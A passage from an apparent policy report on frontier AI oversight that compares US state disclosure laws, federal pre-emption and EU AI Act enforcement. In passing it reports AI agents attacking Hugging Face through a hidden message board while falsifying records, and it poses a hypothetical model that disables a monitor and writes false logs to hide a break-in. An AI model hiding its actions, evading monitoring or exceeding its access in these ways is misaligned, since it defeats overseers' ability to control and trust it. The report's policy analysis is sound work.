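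The companies fear that evaluators could leak trade secrets or take them to rivals. This is reasonable because details of how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and important for safety. In October, METR proposed a compromise with private staff interviews, prompt publication and open disclosure of any limits on access. Anthropic's terms come fairly close to that proposal.

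Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens the company's case. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they will struggle to keep up with the documents while also designing their own tests. Krell is probably right that six people can't cover everything, but a small team can do useful work if its report makes clear what it left out. Two people found serious flaws at OpenAI in three weeks by concentrating on one system.

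### How earlier promises fared

AI companies had made voluntary promises to the White House before. In July 2023, under President Biden, OpenAI, Anthropic and others agreed to test their models internally and externally, share information about risks and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. A year later, MIT Technology Review found progress on testing, cybersecurity and protection against insider threats, but less on publishing what the models could do and on giving outsiders a way to report problems. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports those findings and adds that the companies might have done some of this work without the pledge. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in November 2024 whether they would keep their promises under Trump, only some said they would.

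Companies have their own reasons to protect their systems, but publishing a model's weaknesses mostly benefits other people, so it is unsurprising that public reporting lagged behind. If the Accord follows the same pattern, companies will set up the internal teams on schedule, but the public will learn little from the audits.

OpenAI had also pledged at least 20 percent of its computing power to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, claimed the company had not kept this pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman reaffirmed it in August 2024. An auditor with access to the company's computing records could have settled the dispute.

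Anthropic gave up a more important promise in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported at the time that under its revised policy it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a serious argument for the change, which is that a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals that may be less careful, but a safety promise is most useful when competition makes it hard to keep.

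*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw from the agreement or move the work abroad. The paper suggests that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of doing business. It acknowledges that this would bind only willing companies and that the most powerful systems will need oversight by law. Unlike Anthropic's old pledge, the Accord is a promise shared by six competitors, so none of them loses ground to the others by keeping it, although developers outside the agreement could still benefit.

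### Making supervision mandatory

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a proposal for mandatory oversight in August. ARI (2026) wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's safety framework and send its own examiners to check compliance. Accredited private auditors would help only later, once the market had auditors who could resist pressure from developers. ARI also argues that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from lawsuits.

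In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for an agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, registered outside evaluators would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent serious risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

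Under the draft, the government could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model was foreseeably about to cause a disaster. The disaster would have to involve more than $1 billion in expected damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These conditions would make it hard to repeat the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in preventing another such order. They would also make it hard to act on warning signs. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and a judge might not have accepted in May that messages between agents made a disaster foreseeable.

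A mandatory system could apply to particular models or to the companies that make them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, favour supervising companies, as American law does in banking and insurance. They argue that a model's risks increasingly depend on the software and computing power around it, and that rules tied to a model's characteristics soon become outdated. The July intrusion supports their view, because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A law that covered only released models would not have applied to that model.

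The embedded evaluators lack the powers of bank supervision. Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. METR depends on Anthropic's agreement for its access and can't order changes. Even full legal powers don't guarantee results. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Resident examiners at an AI company would need deadlines for fixing problems and a supervisor willing to enforce them. *Who Can Say No?* adds that the bank comparison doesn't hold across national borders, since a developer can move its work to a country where the examiners have no authority.

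Nuclear regulation offers a model for rules that become stricter as the hazard grows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor and keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. It can use physics to estimate how much radioactive material a reactor holds and what could release it. An agency setting hazard levels for AI would have to rely on capability tests, which can underestimate a model and soon go out of date. Unlike a reactor, a copy of a model's weights can also be moved across the world in hours. Resident inspection is the part of nuclear regulation that applies best to AI, because inspectors can watch how staff handle alarms and repairs even when nobody can calculate the exact risk.

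The other way to make developers careful is to make them pay for harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. For unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, American courts apply strict liability, so the company pays however careful it was. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues for the same rule for advanced AI. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, would apply strict liability only to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence.

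Strict liability would avoid long arguments about what counts as reasonable care in a fast-changing field. But it compensates victims only after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. American nuclear law deals with this by requiring plant operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund in return for a cap on their total liability. Under a similar rule for AI, insurers might demand their own audits, though they would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened. Victims would still have to show whose model caused the harm, and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it when it announced the breach. Strict liability would therefore work only if developers also had to keep logs and warn the people their agents had harmed.

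## State laws on disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to make disclosures. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord sets no penalties, but a state attorney general can sue a company that breaks one of these laws.

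California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047 and presented the new law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York had already passed its own bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which she signed in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with text that closely follows California's law. Illinois then followed the same template and added mandatory audits.

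### The three laws side by side

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "large" developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
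|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety plans and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties only for large ones | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York. Academic research at the state's universities is exempt | The same as California |
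| What large developers publish | A safety plan, and a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | The same as New York |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
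| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents, and requires an anonymous internal channel | No section on whistleblowers | As in California, and also protects any employee who reports a violation |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law requires | The same | The same |
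| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as New York |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Developers below the revenue threshold still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model. But all three penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so smaller developers could ignore these duties without risking a fine under those clauses. The computing threshold may become outdated, as the thresholds in SB 1047 did. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to pass them.

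All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The cyber part of the definition therefore excludes attacks that a criminal directs himself using a model as a tool, although that was the misuse that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

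The definition includes a version of the marginal risk test. It excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic's defence of Claude Fable 5, that eight other models could write the same exploit, would not have qualified for this exception.

### Self-written plans with legal force

SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The developer chooses which tests to run and how much risk to accept. The plan has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. If the developer doesn't publish the plan or follow it, the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

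Suppose a company promises in its plan that an outside team will test every frontier model for biological risk before release, but then releases one without the test. The attorney general could show a violation with just the plan and the missing test, without proving that the model was dangerous or knowing much biology. The company can also improve its methods without waiting for the legislature to rewrite a technical standard.

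The weakness is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. If the plan had said that the company would "consider appropriate external testing", skipping the test would probably not have been a violation. New York's wording may help a little, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nevertheless calls the two states' required frameworks identical.

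A company can also change its plan. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public could rely for a month on a promise the company has already dropped. None of the laws lets an official reject the change.

SB 53 makes a company's safety plan enforceable only if the company adopted it to comply with the law. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it removed the voluntary policy's pledge to pause development, a pledge that SB 53 had probably never made enforceable.

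The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to it. But a lawsuit would embarrass the company and could force it to hand over internal documents, which may worry executives more than the fine.

### An intrusion under all three laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 8 March 2027, a large developer learns that a model in an internal hacking test has broken into a company that makes hospital software and copied some files. Nobody is hurt. The model can count as a frontier model under all three laws even though it is unreleased, because they define the term by how much computing power was used in training.

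The developer first has to decide whether this was a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term in the same way, and it covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

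The first three don't apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the model simply found and used an open connection, the fourth doesn't apply either, and the developer would have no duty under any of the three laws to report the break-in.

Suppose the model also disabled a monitor and wrote false log entries to hide this from the engineers. The exception for tests that provoke deception probably wouldn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking. If the developer accepts that the behaviour shows a higher catastrophic risk, it has to report the behaviour.

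| | Who must be told | Deadline | What the public learns from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 23 March 2027 | An anonymous part of the yearly summary due from 1 January 2028 |
| New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March 2027 | The same, from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 9 a.m. on Thursday 11 March 2027 | The same, by 1 January 2029 |

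The table omits the hospital-software company because none of the laws requires the developer to warn the company. The federal practices of October 2026 give victims priority, but they are voluntary. The first report to the state can be very short, with the date, a plain description of the event and the reasons it qualifies.

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August if the attack counted as a reportable incident, which is debatable. The agents used a message board that the company didn't know about and sometimes falsified records, but outsiders can't easily judge whether they did so to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The public also can't use a records request to find out whether OpenAI reported the attack, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records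 law.

Large developers must also send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential too. Developers don't have to publish any report on a model they never release, so the public may know least about the models with the fewest safeguards.

In California, an engineer who saw warning signs could report them to the attorney general. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, though the state's general whistleblower law covers others who report violations. If the company punishes the engineer, the engineer must show in court that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This protection is useful, but it applies only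 if the engineer reasonably believes that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. An odd message between agents may not be enough to support either belief.

### What SB 53 has produced

The published plans are the most visible result so far, but they are weak evidence that the law changed much. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, though the legislature complained that some of the reporting was inconsistent or incomplete. SB 53 made it harder for a company to stop publishing and gave legal force to the promises in its compliance plan.

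In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune reported that OpenAI admitted the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied. The Midas Project couldn't take its accusation to court, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

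The public has no official count of incidents from the law's first year. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must summarise incident reports for the legislature and the governor. The summary will combine and anonymise the reports, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Penalties will be easier to track because the attorney general must seek them in a civil lawsuit.

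SB 53 does not require any official to grade companies' safety plans. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index gave no company a grade above C+, but it graded each company's safety work as a whole and came out before the law took effect. A useful independent assessment of SB 53 would count the promises in each plan that an outsider could catch the company breaking.

### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

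From 2028, Illinois will require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) advises developers to use the time before then to plan how to combine the audits with their compliance work for California and New York.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no notes. The audit report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important departures, assess the developer's internal controls and describe what the auditor examined. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within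 30 days of receiving it.

This is far more specific than the White House Accord, but the developer still chooses its auditor, and the state can ask only for a redacted version of the report. If a company redacted an embarrassing passage by claiming it was a trade secret, the attorney general might have to sue to read it.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

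Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that may help to create that industry. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for selecting and regulating "independent verification organisations", which must have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also consult working groups on standards. The official digest on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes duties for the agency and these organisations, but none for developers. Each organisation will report to the agency and the legislature once a year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

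Illinois will require audits but will have no list of approved auditors. California, which will not require audits, will have such a list. A developer could reasonably hire a California-approved organisation for its Illinois audit, though the Illinois law does not require this.

The new standards will also have to address less obvious kinds of dependence. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reprinted on a California state senator's site, points out that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with a model from the same family as one that took part in it. The investigators may have had no better tool for reading 70,000 messages, but models from the same family could share blind spots, so auditors should check a sample by hand or with another company's model.

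### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule called pre-emption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

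In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that it crosses state lines and affects national security. Congress had passed no federal law to replace state rules by 31 August, when the California legislature approved SB 813. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, said the state had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026).

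An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the federal government would need Congress or a court to overturn SB 53. The law was still in force in September 2026, when the digest of SB 813 described it as existing law. A court challenge could rest on several arguments, including national security. The closest precedent for that argument is a 2003 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. But that law undercut agreements the president had signed with foreign governments, and SB 53 doesn't conflict with any federal disclosure policy of that kind.

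The government could also argue that one state is regulating the whole country's commerce. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. Developers might prefer a free-speech argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to publish safety plans is probably easier to defend, since the plans mostly concern a company's own testing and security, but a judge could object to making a company publish its opinion of a disputed risk.

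The policy argument for a single federal rule is stronger than the legal one. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that, while the bill awaited the governor's signature, critics warned it could "fracture national policy". In the hospital-software example, the developer would notify four state offices on two deadlines, but would tell CAISI and the NSA only if it chose to. Each state office would hold details that foreign spies might want, and might lack the specialists to understand them. A state official could also have to judge whether national security required a redaction.

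The three laws are similar in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common approach, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds in each state. MultiState (2025) suggested that this kind of alignment could help the laws survive a federal challenge. A company can write one plan for all three states and one report for each model, and meet the shorter deadline everywhere. But no state has promised to keep its law aligned with the others, and a fourth state could copy these laws and add a much heavier duty.

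The states' best reply is that there are no binding federal rules to replace theirs. The testing set up by Executive Order 14409 and the October practices for incidents are voluntary, and the Accord has no legal force. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the EU's rules would be the main ones still requiring American developers to publish a safety plan.

Federal standards could also replace some or all of the states' requirements. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's reporting rule. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard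 also required comparable audits.

A guidance document can qualify, so a state could give legal force to voluntary federal advice. A developer that chose to follow the advice and then failed to do so would be breaking state law. The October practices probably don't qualify, because they set no firm deadline for reporting incidents to the government. If NIST added a 72-hour deadline, states could adopt the practices as their standard for incident reports without waiting for Congress. The country would then have something close to a single reporting rule, although state law would still govern the duties to publish safety plans.

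## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office. A year after the rules took effect, the office gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their makers.

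### Duties that grow with risk

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four basic duties for providers of general-purpose models. A provider must keep technical documentation for officials who ask for it, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models with published weights only have to do the last two, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

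Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. These models are the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could do large-scale harm across the EU. Providers must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times as high. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model is an exception. For example, a company whose training run went badly might submit test scores showing that its model is far weaker than others of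 the same size. The burden of proof is on the company, and the Commission must reject the argument if the evidence is too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. After six months, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation, but only with new reasons.

### What compute misses

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of training tokens, and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over the threshold but make it hardly more dangerous.

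The larger problem is that efficient training can keep a capable model below the threshold. The base model of DeepSeek's R1, a leading model when it came out, used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total.

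Compute is still useful as a first filter, because a company can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, without a new law. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026. The European Commission (2024) estimated that training a model at this threshold costs tens of millions of euros. That cost falls as chips and methods improve, so an unchanged threshold covers smaller companies over time.

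### The safety chapter, step by step

The Act describes the systemic-risk duties in a few lines. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out a procedure for meeting them. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary and applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose a developer is preparing a model that is unusually good at hacking.

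The developer first writes a framework, much like the safety plans that California and New York require. The framework must include a forecast of when the developer's models will pass the highest risk level that any of them has reached so far, along with the assumptions behind the forecast. A developer that gives its first notice on 15 September must finish the framework by 13 October, or at least two weeks before release if that is earlier.

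The developer then identifies the model's risks. It must consider four: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It also looks for others, such as threats to fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk, for example a criminal using the model to hack a chain of hospitals.

Next, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines measurable risk levels, such as "takes over an undefended network" and "takes over a defended one", and specifies the safeguards each one requires. The developer sets these levels itself but must justify them and allow a margin for error.

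The developer then tests the model's abilities and gathers outside evidence, including what rival models can do, which helps it judge marginal risk. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation, gives filtered training data and staged access as examples. The Code encourages narrow measures that leave useful abilities intact, such as blocking help with biological weapons without weakening help with medical research. If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, the developer should withhold or withdraw the model. Under the Code's precautionary principle, patchy evidence is not a reason to ignore a risk, so a developer could not have used the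 inconclusive biology trial to justify skipping safeguards.

The developer must also protect the unreleased weights from theft. It names the kinds of thieves it is defending against, which must include outside criminals and dishonest employees, and chooses protections suited to those threats.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards. The main difference from a licence is that the office doesn't have to approve the report, so the developer can launch the same day. In some circumstances, the developer can send an interim version and complete the report up to 15 business days after launch. The office may learn about a danger in time to ask questions, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it any time to do so before launch.

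After release, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, reassess it when something important changes, and report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Updates then follow every four weeks, with a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution (Future of Life Institute, 2025). OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Californian law would have allowed until 4 August.

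### What the public gets to read

The AI Office receives far more than the public does.

| Subject | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, within five business days of its completion | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Report on a new model | Full text | A summary on the same condition, without sensitive details |
| Serious incident | Reports by the deadlines above | No report required |
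| Technical documentation | On request | Nothing |
| Training content | The documentation, on request | A summary, for every general-purpose model |
| Models with systemic risk | Notices from providers | A list that the Commission must publish |

The Code's summaries are a weak substitute for the full reports because the company decides what to leave out, and outsiders cannot check whether it left out too much.

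In November, the signatories of an open letter to EU leaders made a related complaint about what the office can check. The strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the signatories wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

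Meta has the same legal duties as the others. A signatory can point to the Code to show how it complies, while a company that stays out must demonstrate another adequate method for the Commission to assess. Signing makes the review more predictable, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a formal European standard can create a legal presumption that a company complies.

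Signing the safety chapter is also poor evidence that a company's models have strong safeguards. Google and xAI both signed it a year before FAR.AI reported cheaply breaking their models' safeguards.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, get access to a model to run its own evaluation, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3 percent limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which its board would take far more seriously than California's limit of $1 million.

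The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they fail. It may have little choice, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters expected the safety chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. That is about two to seven staff per company, and many of these companies release several models a year.

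The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August and says the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as legally binding, although a company may decline to answer a simple request under other parts of the Act.

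The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to *KI-Angriffe*. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. However, the Code depends on companies describing dangers candidly, and they may describe fewer if officials treat each warning as a reason to block a release.

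OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In November the Commission was asking for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the Commission was also planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information".

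As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines or corrective orders against providers of general-purpose models, so the evidence for the Act's effect on safety is still indirect. It consists mainly of companies writing reports and answering questions. Four months is too short to call the absence of fines and orders a failure.

### The research exemption

The outcome of the planned proceedings could depend on a gap in the law. The Act doesn't cover models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply to the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

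The Commission has at least two replies. Soares wrote that two OpenAI models powered the agents, and the exemption would not cover either model if it was already on sale in Europe. The Code also calls for risk assessment throughout development, so a company that sells advanced models in Europe arguably has to manage the risks of the tests that produce them. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents showed a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If both arguments fail, the Act will be weakest during tests in which developers switch off their safeguards.

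### Military uses and American control

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a European army licenses a commercial model and adapts it to select targets, the army's system is outside the Act, but the developer must still give the AI Office a report on the commercial model because it sells that model to other customers. If a police force then used the army's system for ordinary policing, the exclusion would no longer apply.

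The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so legislators had little room to regulate AI used for national security. An office in Brussels with details of 27 countries' military AI would also be an obvious target for spies. But armed forces may want fewer limits than other customers, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed, and no EU rule of this kind covers how they use a model. National parliaments and courts have to oversee that use, and some are much better at it than others.

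The second difficulty is that most leading developers are American. The Commission can demand a model for testing, but the US government may tell the company not to hand it over. This concern is realistic because the US government has already made a short-lived request to keep unreleased models from Britain's AISI. During the 18 days of the June export order, an evaluator in Brussels could not legally have tested Claude Fable 5. European institutions that wanted Mythos had already found that their access depended heavily on the US government.

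If a company refused to cooperate because of American orders, the Commission could keep its model off the European market. This would protect Europeans from a model nobody in Europe has tested, but it would also deny the model to European hospitals and security teams, as an American export ban would. The threat of exclusion works best against a company that wants to sell in Europe and is free to cooperate.

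Enforcement can also strain relations with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reported. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably get a similar reaction. The Commission has to decide whether to accept that reaction, but sparing American companies for diplomatic reasons would make the rules look unfair to Mistral.

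### Whether the rules hold Europe back

Critics say the Act makes Europe poorer without making it safer, because compliance takes money and engineers' time, and because companies launch products elsewhere first. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The EU has partly given way. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments delayed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models went ahead.

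Europeans have waited longer for some AI products. Britain is a useful comparison because its privacy law is much like the EU's, but it has neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

| Product | Britain | EU | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator's questions |
| Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded EU users | Unpredictable European regulation |
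| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | December 2024 | Spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | February 2025 | February 2025, over two months after the US | No detailed reason |

These cases support the claim that European regulation delays products, but they are weak evidence against the general-purpose duties. All four launches came before those duties applied, and the reasons companies gave mostly concerned privacy or competition law, though Meta may have been anticipating the AI Act when it wrote its licence. It is hard to find a clear case since August 2025 of a company withholding a frontier model from Europe because of these duties. However, companies seldom explain launch dates, and they may have slowed launches everywhere to write their reports. The US government caused the clearest withdrawal of 2026, that of Fable 5.

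The extra cost for large developers is probably modest, because they already test their models and California requires a similar plan. Most of them signed the Code and still sell in Europe. Not all small companies oppose enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized European technology firms, complained after the Hugging Face attack that Europe had responded with "silence".

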